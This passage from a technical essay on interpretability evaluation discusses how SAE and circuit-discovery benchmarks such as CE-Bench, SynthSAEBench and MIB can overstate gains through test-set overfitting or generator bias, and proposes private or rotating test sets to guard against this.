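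Klotz and colleagues also ran their tests on untrained SAEs. Even without training, larger dictionaries matched attributes better because they offered more latents to choose from. The matching score therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. CE-Bench also favours large dictionaries, because it takes the maximum over all latents, but it does not correct for this.

This may be why the three evaluations give conflicting results on dictionary size. CE-Bench scores rose steadily as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Sensitivity fell with size. In the image experiments, larger dictionaries matched attributes better but tended to respond less correctly when an attribute changed. A team choosing a dictionary size would reach different conclusions depending on the evaluation it used. Generating more stories or images would not resolve the conflict, because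 the scores measure different qualities.

### New artificial models

SynthSAEBench can produce new test material at almost no cost, as long as someone changes the artificial model and not just the activations drawn from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the generator so that users can alter each assumption separately:

| Property | In the standard model | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 25 shared factors with a scale of 0.1 make features fire together | More factors or stronger ones |
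| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root | Deeper or wider trees, or none |
| Firing rates | From 40% for the commonest features to 0.05% for the rarest | A steeper or flatter decline |
| Strength | An average of 4 to 5 when a feature fires | More variation from one firing to the next |

The ranking of designs mostly held when these properties varied. The one exception was that the basic SAE with the ReLU encoder matched the true directions better than any other design when strengths were highly variable. So changing one setting can alter even a broad ranking, and a team that tunes only on the standard model would not see this.

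*HiPACE* (2026) tested a theory of feature absorption in a similar way. Its 507-row sweep varied the size of the hierarchy, the sparsity, and the correlation between sibling features (from 0 to 0.6). The theory's bound correctly predicted where absorption would occur at all four extremes of the sweep. This is a good way to test a tuned design because it deliberately includes the conditions where a claim is most likely to fail.

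The formula for new datasets also applies to artificial models, but here the old suite contains only one model. Tests on new models can therefore reliably detect an inflation only if it exceeds 2.8 times the normal spread of gains between models. The design that Claude tuned on the standard model beat Matryoshka's F1 by 0.09. If gains normally vary by 0.02 between models, the smallest inflation a replication could reliably detect would be 0.056, over half the lead. Testing both designs on twenty new models would also measure the spread, and would take less than a day of training.

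### Public and private data in MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose two of the four main tasks in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because interpretability researchers had not studied them. They warned that work on the same few tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". The benchmark compares two kinds of interpretability method. One kind looks for circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. The other, which includes SAEs, looks for the features of an activation that represent a particular concept.

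Each task has a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick experiments and a private test set for the leaderboard. The two test sets are the same size within each task. Arithmetic, for example, has 1,000 examples in each, while simple multiple-choice questions about colours have only 50. In one task, the model completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The private test set for this task uses names, objects, places and sentence templates that appear in none of the public sets.

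To score a circuit, MIB replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from an altered input and measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remains. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages this over circuits of many sizes (higher is better). The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's (lower is better).

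Mueller and colleagues ran existing circuit methods on both test sets. For the strongest method, EAP-IG-inputs, CMD never differed by more than 0.01 between the sets. CPR was also mostly similar, but on hard science questions with Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, close to the 0.25 of a random circuit. Repeated tuning can't explain this drop because the method is older than the benchmark, so something about the questions or the evaluation must differ between the two sets. If they had tested only a heavily tuned method, the same drop would have looked like severe overfitting.

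A 2025 competition gave outside teams a chance to use the private set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for circuit methods from three teams but doesn't compare public with private results. Its tables label the scores as private, but the rows for older methods match MIB's published public scores. This hardly matters where the two sets agree, but it means the tables can't show whether a team's gain over the older methods held up on private data.

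One of the teams scored its methods on both sets. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several existing methods and tuned the settings on validation data. These are their average gains in CPR over EAP-IG-inputs across three combinations of model and task:

| Method | Gain on public set | Gain on private set |
|---|---|---|
| One method's scores used to start another | +0.06 | +0.16 |
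| Average of three methods | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Both combined | +0.21 | +0.24 |

The best method's gain carried over completely. The other two moved in opposite directions, as one would expect from noise. One of the three tasks has only 50 examples per set. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't exactly reproduce the public baseline they copied from MIB.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a competition paper with the same main title, give a clearer example of a shrinking gain. They used validation scores to choose among several ways of assembling circuits, then ran the chosen one on the public test set. Its CPR averaged 0.15 higher than the standard method's on validation data. On the test set, the advantage fell to 0.02, and it shrank in all six combinations of model and task.

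Choosing the best of a short list would produce this pattern without many rounds of adaptation. The test set also used new names and templates in half of the six cases, which may have contributed. Still, about five-sixths of the measured gain disappeared on the test set, even though the tuning was fairly modest. Readers could not have detected this loss from validation scores alone.

MIB's private set protects only the scores that people submit to the leaderboard. Two circuit papers from autumn 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, evaluate on the public test data, which anyone can use as often as they like, though *Slaying the Hydra* uses single, untuned runs. Over time, the public set may come to be used for circuits as SAEBench is for dictionaries. The private set could then serve as a check if enough authors submit to it.

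### How generated material can mislead

A language model can write many new stories, but they will all share its recurring patterns. Tian and colleagues found that 27.9% of pairs of generated passages shared a run of at least two tokens leading up to the point where the latent should fire, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real passages. Longer overlaps were nearly as rare as in real text. Repeated phrases are the easiest pattern to measure, though, and subtler ones, such as always making an example too clear, could matter more.

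The generator is in effect one more level of the sample. If a design's gain varies between generators with a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$, a test that uses $g$ generators has an extra term in its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{g} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m\,t}$$

With a single generator, adding more concepts $m$ or texts per concept $t$ doesn't change the first term. Repeated design choices can also fit this term. If a team tunes for a year on stories by GPT-4.1, the team will probably see the same lead on new GPT-4.1 stories, even if the lead vanishes on human writing. Generating part of the test with a model that nobody used during tuning, or adding a small sample of human texts, would help to expose this.

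New texts about the same concepts also change only one level of the sample. MIB's private names and templates, for example, test whether a circuit method depends on particular words, but the tasks and language models are the same as in the public set.

### Replacing the test regularly

To prevent overfitting, researchers have to stop using a test set to choose designs before they have based many choices on it. The simplest scheme would be to introduce a new test suite each year. Teams would tune on last year's suite, freeze their designs, and receive one score on the new suite. The new suite would then become public for the following year's tuning. Each final score would come from data that could not have influenced the design.

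Scores from different years would not be directly comparable, since one year's concepts may be harder, so the organisers would need to score the same few reference dictionaries every year. For example, a reference could score 70% one year and 67% the next. A new design that scores 74% in the first year then beats the reference by 4 points, and one that scores 73% in the second year beats it by 6. With 113 unrelated datasets each year and the usual 3-point spread, the difference between those two gains has a standard error of 0.4 points. Scoring both designs on the same suite would lower it to about 0.28, so rescoring old designs is better whenever their dictionaries are still available.

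The supply of concepts is the main constraint. Releasing a new suite of 113 datasets every year for five years would take 565 labelled datasets, and later suites might drift towards whatever concepts were still easy to find. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions in Thai, avoids drift by collecting everything at the start. It has a published validation set, a test set that will never be published, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the test set if it leaks. Across 13 models, scores on the test set were within 0.07 points of scores on the whole benchmark. An SAE benchmark could do the same by collecting 301 datasets, publishing 113 at random and keeping the other 188 private, which would be about enough to detect later whether scores had been inflated by 1 point.

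Most of the work in testing on new data is finding or labelling the data and checking that the labels mean what they should. After set-up, running sae-probes on 188 new datasets should take about eight minutes per SAE, so scoring all 252 of the original SAEBench dictionaries would take about 35 hours on one machine. Rerunning the original sparse probing with five seeds takes about 15 minutes per SAE and needs no new data, but it reveals only lucky runs of the evaluation. A permanent private test needs new data only once, but it also needs a host willing to run submissions for years, and it slowly becomes less reliable as people see the results.

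Reseeding is practical for every claimed improvement, and building new artificial models is practical for any design that a team has tuned on synthetic data. A full replication with new concepts takes enough work that it makes sense only occasionally, for many designs at once, and only if the old suite was large enough for the comparison to detect a difference.
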